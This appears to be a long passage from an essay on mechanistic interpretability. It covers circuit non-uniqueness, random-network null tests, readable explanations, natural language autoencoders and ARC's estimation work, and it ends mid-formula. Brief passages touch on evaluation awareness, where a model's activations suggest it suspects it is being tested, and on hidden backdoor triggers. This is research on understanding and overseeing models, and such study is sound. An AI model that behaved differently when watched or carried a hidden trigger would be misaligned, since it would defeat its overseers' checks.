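Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, measuring the total more carefully won't tell you what they are, but learning that the first is 4 more than the second will. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every explanation that isn't equivalent to it. This depends on the evidence as well as the network. In the addition network, tests with (4, 5, 6) couldn't identify the partial sum, but tests with (3, 6, 8) could.

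### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues counted how many explanations of a network can pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

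They first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Researchers can interpret the same neuron as different logic gates, depending on which activations they count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.5 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cutoff of 1.5 it is an AND gate.

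The researchers also started with algorithms and looked for places in the network where they fit. They tried two. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms got perfect scores on interchange interventions, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

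These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. For another XOR network, the paper lists the four algorithms out of 56 that passed, and two of the four are really the same. A neuron that computes "not both" in one computes "both" in the other, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. But much of the disagreement is real. Each of the four algorithms also fitted the network in more than one place, so the test couldn't show which neuron did which job.

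The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count excluded the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Real models also use the same neurons for many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than their size suggests.

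Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, but these results suggest they should usually write "a circuit" until they have looked for others.

Two explanations can also differ because they describe different networks that learned different algorithms, in which case both can be correct. *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, found that some networks do modular addition by adding angles, as on a clock face, while others average two points on a circle. Some networks ran several imperfect procedures in parallel, so it makes little sense to ask which one was the network's real algorithm.

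### Interchangeable groups of neurons

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each. The language models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question about the country into a run on the two-step question, the model tended to give the intermediate answer, "France", rather than "Paris".

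Copying all 12 activations made three models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, the copied group contained two non-overlapping sets of neurons, either of which was enough to change the preference. A researcher who found only one of these sets would be wrong to call it the only cause, even if the experiment was sound.

There is also a general argument that large models should have many such alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same result.

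### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A brain scan measures many places at once, so some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

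*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. The paper cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and even causal tests produced plausible explanations of such networks.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with sparse autoencoders trained on randomised versions of the same models. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To randomise them, the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights the same. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which words in new text would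 activate the feature.

The descriptions worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones in many settings, especially for the larger models. They worked no better than chance in a control where the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. This suggests that the structure comes largely from the text. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word that a description can capture.

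In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the randomised models they mostly responded to one word or a few. So the descriptions of the random networks weren't exactly false, but it would be a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the model had learned the concepts.

### Random networks as a null test

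A researcher can check for this mistake by asking how often a random network would do as well as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The next step is to randomise the weights, apply exactly the same method, and record the new score. After B random networks, the p-value is

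p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to BERT, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes at every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Words like "awful" are already in the review, and random layers evidently preserve enough of that information for a probe to use. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

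What a test measures depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the model, and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Probes on the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. The later layers had therefore learned something about geography, but probe accuracy on those layers alone would have greatly overstated how much.

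Yavuz found that a comparison with random neurons can also be too easy to pass. In a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied. There was no sign that the chosen neurons carried information about any particular city.

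Comparing a trained network with a random one is a good way to catch explanations that don't reflect anything the network learned, but it doesn't help to choose between explanations that do. Few random networks compute XOR, so all 85 circuits in the trained network could pass this kind of test.

### An explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader change, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which causal questions the explanation must answer, which forms of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would then look for the explanation e with the lowest average error:

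L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L, not counting differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several candidates tie, the researchers should report all of them.

The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals X. A circuit with only A, in which B is set to 0, gives the right output every time, and so does a circuit with only B. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But the researcher can also ask what happens when X is 0 and somebody sets one component to 1:

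| | Ordinary outputs | X is 0, A set to 1 | X is 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Equal to X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Equal to X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Equal to X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | Equal to X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components now gives the right answer in every column. Adding questions can reduce the number of perfect candidates but never increase it. This is a good reason to ask more questions, but the example is easy because we knew about both routes from the beginning. According to the paper, finding the interventions that separate the candidates in a large network is an open problem.

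It also doesn't stop people from choosing questions that favour their own explanation, but they would have to say which questions they chose, so readers could object.

### Stating the claim and its assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 propose making this kind of disclosure normal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the class of explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence.

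One example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer's activations, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that this intervention works on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on a new kind of attack.

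The choice of interventions limits what anyone can discover. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will never reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet will.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use to mean only that a probe can find the information. The paper acknowledges this and attributes the gap between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

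Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a paper's abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and how it supports the claim. The paper should also list its assumptions in a numbered section, offer a way to test or challenge each of the main ones, and discuss what follows if they are false. For example, one assumption of activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route through the network.

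Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers, which they chose rather than sampled at random. One person made the first assessment. None of the papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim, and another three partly did so.

Two people then independently assessed 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no section dedicated to assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether a paper has one, so this result adds very little to the earlier count of 0 out of 10. By their assessments, between 19 and 26 papers substituted a metric for an argument, depending on how strictly one resolves their disagreements. They agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how well each disclosed its assumptions.

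The case for disclosure doesn't really depend on these counts, because a reader can't judge whether a circuit is the only one without knowing which alternatives the researchers ruled out. Lin and Liu mention the worry that researchers might fill the new section with boilerplate, which seems more serious than any doubt about the counts.

### When two interpretations are the same

To report a class of equivalent explanations, researchers need a way to decide whether two explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR algorithms that differ only in their labels would presumably be equivalent under this definition.

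Researchers cannot examine every possible network, so they can use an approximation that compares two models without interpreting either. They make variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation the same. They then compare the activations. If a model's variants resemble each other no more than they resemble the other model, the two models probably share an interpretation. The comparison produces a score from 0 to 1.

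For a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks from each program. Pairs of networks built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs built from different sorting programs, and 0.01 for pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program.

They also compared language models on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. The average equivalence scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Researchers could save a lot of work with this method by interpreting a small model and applying the result to a large one that scored as equivalent. However, the method requires information about which components are irrelevant,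 and here that information came from the published circuits. If those circuits aren't unique, the variants may not be as harmless as they look.

### Whether the disagreement matters

A pragmatist can reply that it doesn't matter which explanation people use if all the surviving ones give the same answers to the questions people ask. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

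Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, as if the models used a separate mechanism for rare words. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and swapping activations between the two kinds of input did no harm. They then trained small networks that did use two mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference.

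*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis instead of the words, and its result was much less reassuring. European law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. The study searched for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. About 48% of those circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers were most important.

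These circuits also behaved differently, agreeing barely more often than chance. The study is therefore a poor example of equally good explanations, since two circuits that behave differently can't both match the model. It does show, for one model and one task, that bad explanations can pass under common settings.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that the pragmatist's reply handles less well. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and outputs the masculine "el doctor". A single neuron determines the gender. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is assigning gender by profession, which looks like bias, but if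 it detects men, the model is just applying Spanish grammar.

Either explanation is good enough to predict the neuron's activity on more text of the same kind. But they give different predictions for a sentence in which the doctor is a woman, and someone worried about bias would care about that case.

The example is invented, but the same thing happens with real models. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified versions of language models that behaved much like the originals on familiar data. They matched less well on new data, such as programming languages not seen in training, and often made the originals look worse at generalising than they were.

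The pragmatist is right as long as the questions stay the same, but people usually want explanations that also answer questions they haven't asked yet. A researcher who knows that both readings of the neuron fit the evidence has a reason to test the model on a sentence about a female doctor, while one who stopped at the first reading that passed has no particular reason to.

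## Explanations that people can read

Anyone can understand the explanations "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men", which lead to different predictions. Few explanations that pass a causal test are as clear. Some researchers think an explanation has failed if nobody can understand it, however accurately it describes the network.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) takes this view because people may have to stop an AI agent before it issues a mistaken refund, and they can spot the mistake only if they understand a description of what the agent is doing. Yang therefore rules out explanations that are clear only as mathematics. For example, one version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has layers with well-defined mathematical roles, such as compressing the model's representation of the text.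 An engineer could know all these roles and still not know how the model interprets a customer's message.

### Who has to understand it

People differ in what they can understand. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) point out in *What is Interpretability?* that an explanation may make sense to the engineer who built a medical network but not to the radiologist who uses it.

Readers also need different things from an explanation. One explanation of the pneumonia classifier is that it raises its score when it detects Mount Sinai's metal token. A radiologist could act on that immediately by giving less weight to high scores on Mount Sinai films. An engineer would want to know what to change in the training data or the network. A patient would first need to know what the token is, and would then probably ask whether the diagnosis was right, which the explanation doesn't settle.

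Erasmus and colleagues suspect that people who demand "explainable" networks often want something that doctors, patients and the general public could all follow. Perhaps only a simple model could satisfy all three groups, and a simple model may be less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues would rather keep the complex model and give each group an explanation it can use.

### Readable, plausible and true

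An explanation can be readable, meaning its audience can follow it, and plausible, meaning they find it convincing, without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that turns a language model's activations into sentences. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool's output included the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text didn't mention that source, but the claim is readable and probably seems more plausible to people who know more about Korean history.

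Other false explanations are easier to catch. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a similar tool on a sentence that gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The output gave his full name as "Kristopher Ellis" and, a few words later, as "Tracy Ellzell". Because these names conflict, a reader could tell that something was wrong without seeing the original sentence.

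True explanations can also seem implausible. Most radiologists, for example, would probably have doubted the one about inverted colours. False explanations that seem plausible are more dangerous, though, because people have less reason to check them.

### Networks as already explainable

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any other scientific phenomenon. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades breast tissue density on mammograms. In clinical use, it agreed with experts on 90% of images when sorting them into four categories.

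We could explain one of the network's grades in Hempel's way by listing every weight, connection and pixel brightness, adding the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and deducing the grade. We could explain its accuracy by citing the training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms in the training set, and inferring that a network trained this way will usually be right. We could also trace the signals from layer to layer as causes, or list the network's parts and what each does, as the new mechanists recommend.

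The weights of a single network determine what it would do with a new mammogram, whereas we can't infer from the baldness of the Greensbury School Board whether joining it would make anyone go bald. One might still doubt that the weights count as a law, any more than the board's baldness does.

Erasmus and colleagues add that complexity can't make a phenomenon less explainable. If a conclusion follows from ten premises, we can replace one premise with a thousand others that together imply that premise. The result is harder to follow and probably a worse explanation, but it is still a valid deduction. They conclude that people who see a trade-off between accuracy and explainability have misdescribed it, because a more complex network is harder to understand but no less explainable.

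They define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". It starts with an explanation that somebody can't follow and produces another that they can. There are several ways to do this:

- We can explain less. If a network has learned to output |x|, the absolute value of its input, then "the output equals the input" is a complete explanation for positive numbers.
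- We can approximate the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree can match a network as closely as we like, but the trees that match useful networks tend to be very large.
- We can translate the explanation into more familiar terms, for instance by finding out that a variable *v* stands for white tissue on the mammogram.

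This makes interpretability a relation between two explanations, so we don't have to decide whether a network is interpretable in itself. But the new explanation may be less accurate than the old one. For example, a small decision tree is readable because it leaves out most of what the network does.

### A correct explanation that nobody understands

Some philosophers hold that explaining is something people do for an audience. On their view, a printout of the mammogram network's weights explains nothing, because no one could read it and understand how the network works.

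Erasmus and colleagues reply that people need an explanation of something to understand it, but can have the explanation without understanding it. They suggest that this is part of learning, since people often have an explanation before they understand it. They are right about the distinction, but the comparison with learning is less convincing. A student who can recite a proof without following it usually has a teacher who does follow it, whereas nobody has ever understood the network's printout.

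Even so, an explanation that nobody understands can be useful. We need the full network to check how often a decision tree disagrees with it, and a computer can work through a deduction too long for a person. Erasmus and colleagues mention the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), whose proof relies on a computer for some steps. Mathematicians can accept this proof and still want a shorter one.

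The objection is correct about what the printout fails to do, but doesn't show that the printout is worthless. Whether to call it an explanation is mostly a choice of words, although Erasmus and colleagues would presumably advise people with a legal right to an explanation to demand an interpretation instead.

Their theory doesn't say what makes one explanation easier to understand than another. They leave that question to psychologists, but admit that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without answering it. Researchers who study language models tend to avoid the problem by assuming that a short English description is readable, and then test whether it is accurate.

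### Scoring a label

The usual test dates from 2023, when researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation at each word and wrote a short label, such as "words about hospitals". A language model acting as a judge then read only the label and some new text, and predicted the activation at each word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

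Here is an invented example with two possible labels for the same neuron:

| | The | nurse | left | the | ward | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about hospitals" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "people who work in hospitals" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first label scores almost 1. The second scores about 0.70, because the judge expected nothing at "ward".

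GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, and only a little over 1,000 of them have labels that scored 0.8 or higher. Labels for the features of sparse autoencoders usually score higher, but Heap and colleagues found that they can also score well on a randomised network.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are on the right scale. If the real activations in the table were a tenth as large, neither label's score would change, even though the judge would be predicting 8 where the real value was 0.7. And the score doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron.

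### Putting the predictions back

A harder test is to replace the real activations with the ones the judge predicted from the labels, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it gets at predicting text. Researchers measure this with the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse. They can compare the result with simply deleting the activations:

share of performance recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with predictions) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

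If the original loss is 3.0, deletion raises it to 3.5, and using the activations predicted from the labels gives 3.4, then those predictions have reversed 20% of the increase caused by deletion.

The OpenAI team tried this with single neurons, and in 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tried it with a whole layer of a language model. They first replaced the layer with a sparse version whose components are easier to label. When they then replaced the components' activations with ones predicted from the labels, the model did about as badly as when they set the layer's output to zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the labels needed more detail.

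Labels that look good one at a time can fail together. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on a given word. A judge that wrongly predicts activity for just 1% of the inactive features will mark about 100 of them as active, twice the number of features that are actually active.

### Translating activations into sentences

Other tools describe a whole activation at once. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such oracles on about a million examples.

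Anthropic's tool, a natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a high fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

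An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Without that step, some early versions produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well on the altered text, so it probably relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

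These descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. This made the researchers suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

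The researchers also tested whether editing one description could change what Claude wrote. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between them to Claude's original activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

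But the tools' explanations contain many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about people, places and other entities, and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend paying attention to themes, and to claims that recur over several neighbouring words.

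Lek and colleagues tested four versions that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. More than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. Yet a judge who read only the descriptions could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. The descriptions evidently contained a lot of correct information, but a reader couldn't easily tell which parts were correct.

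It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three new versions, false claims and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved. They attribute this to the reward, which favours any text that helps rebuild the activation. For example, mentioning an invented king from the right dynasty may improve the reconstruction more than a true but vague statement.

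True information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbaliser correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it would be without the description, and the description earns no reward. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that rewards such information. In their experiments, it kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims.

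*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well even when few of its claims are true. The researchers trained two autoencoders for the model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was attending to and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The two reached similar FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims were accurate, and only 0.7% of the second's.

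One possible reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly when told to make everything up, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word. The researchers used a small, fairly old model and less training data than Anthropic had, so better versions may not fail this badly. But a high FVE isn't enough to show that a description is true.

### Whose knowledge the sentences contain

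All of these checks concern the text that the model read. Claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check because no one can look up the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check them indirectly by searching the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, before and after rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The signs became rarer or stayed equally common in every test. This suggests that the descriptions track something about the model, at least at the level of themes.

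A verbaliser can also draw on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave Llama 3.1 the activations from another copy of itself and asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. It answered 64% of the questions correctly, and scored the same when given only the text. Another model, Ministral, did better with only the text (68%) than with the activations (61%). When the verbaliser knew facts that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

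*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make such errors easier to spot. It first reconstructs the original text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which people can inspect. This should help with invented details, but describing the text doesn't explain what the model being studied did with it.

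A readable explanation can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers had this problem.

### The reader's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders to show how explanations depend on the reader's concepts, because these tools appear to find features without human guidance.

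In symbols, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers who use this method have already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. If a network stored some concept in another way, the autoencoder would still return a short list of features.

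Some autoencoders keep only the strongest features for each input, which assumes that weak ones don't matter. But if the X-ray classifier added up faint signs of disease from a hundred places in the lungs, an autoencoder that kept only the twenty strongest features might preserve the metal token and lose most of the signs of disease.

The person who writes the labels adds further assumptions. A radiologist might label a feature "chest drain" where an engineer would write "thin bright line". Both labels could score well on the same X-rays, but only the radiologist's would suggest that the classifier was detecting the treatment instead of the disease.

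Whether an explanation succeeds also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. For example, an explanation with a low average error can still fail in rare cases.

Some explanations are still better than others. The radiologist's concepts determine which labels she considers, but they have no effect on what happens to the score when somebody removes the drain from the image.

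### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

A network may also use concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide such concepts into those that people could learn with effort and good explanations, and "alien concepts" that people could never understand. If the important parts of a network's computation rely on alien concepts, nobody will be able to explain those parts to us.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data. The strong version covers everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. Both allow people plenty of time, external memory and other tools, but apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They think interpretability needs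 the weak version to be true.

There is some evidence that people can understand explanations of neural networks. Researchers worked out how a network does modular addition, and an ordinary Go player could learn the trick that beat the best Go programs. People also acquire new concepts all the time, and few of the concepts in a modern physics textbook would have made sense to anyone in 1800. But the successes with networks come from a biased sample, because researchers tend to analyse behaviours that look simple, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse circuits.

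Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so perhaps some minds can understand anything that other minds of the same class can. But running a program is different from understanding it, so we would need another reason to think that understanding is universal too.

One argument against the principle is that what a network has learned may have no short description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect about rich tasks. Another is that some information may be hard to put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to express it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden backdoor couldn't describe what triggers it, even if other methods could detect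 the trigger. But people might still understand the trigger once they found it another way, which weakens the example as evidence against the principle. Paulo and Belrose showed that a certain kind of short label loses too much information, but a longer explanation might still work.

The principle is hard to test as worded. If researchers fail to understand a network, a defender of the principle can say that the network belongs to a higher complexity class. The weak version also needs a measure of "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, for example, variance explained. But the autoencoder that began with false statements explained 68% of the variance even though almost everything in its descriptions was wrong. Even with a better measure, the part that people failed to understand could include the behaviour they were most worried about.

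The principle also leaves open which people have to understand a network. If specialists could understand a medical network after ten years of work, the principle would hold for that network, but patients would still need someone to explain the specialists' findings to them. The evidence so far supports optimism about some behaviours of some networks, which is enough to justify trying to understand them but not enough to rely on. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, avoids the question by not requiring that people be able to read its explanations.

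## Explanations that no person needs to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposes writing explanations in some formal language and giving them to an algorithm that would use them to answer questions about the network's behaviour.

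Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, so an explanation of the finished network should mainly account for the loss it reached. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post by ARC about a collection of tiny trained networks, therefore equates an explanation with a mechanistic estimate of the loss, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than measured on examples. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses among ten options, we can estimate that it is right 10% of the time without looking at its weights. A better explanation gives an estimate closer to the true figure.

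### Deduction and sampling

People usually measure how well a network performs by running it on a random sample of inputs and averaging the results. When Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia classifier on new films, they assumed that it would do about as well on similar films they hadn't tested. This is inductive reasoning, which ARC's estimators aren't allowed to use on the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that they must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed.

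The rule can produce odd estimates. Suppose a network reads n bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has been given those 100 outputs but no structural reason to expect the same from the other inputs. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving it.

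This seems perverse when samples are cheap, but sampling fails for events too rare to turn up in the sample. ARC imagines a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this out by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total, or fewer if they also understand how each condition arises.

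The example still uses some sampling, but it needs fewer samples because the conditions are known to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC's approach is to assume independence by default and revise the estimate whenever somebody points out a connection. People already reason this way about the digits of π when they guess, without a proof, that a tenth of them are zeros.

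### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges an estimate mainly by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can always achieve an error at least as low with the same computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

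ARC's first attempt to state the principle had a loophole. A network's average output is a single number, so the "explanation" could consist of that number, and the estimator could just repeat it. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network M two inputs, a context c and a further input x, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The estimator G receives the network's parameters θ, the explanation π, the context c and the number N. It must satisfy

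E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

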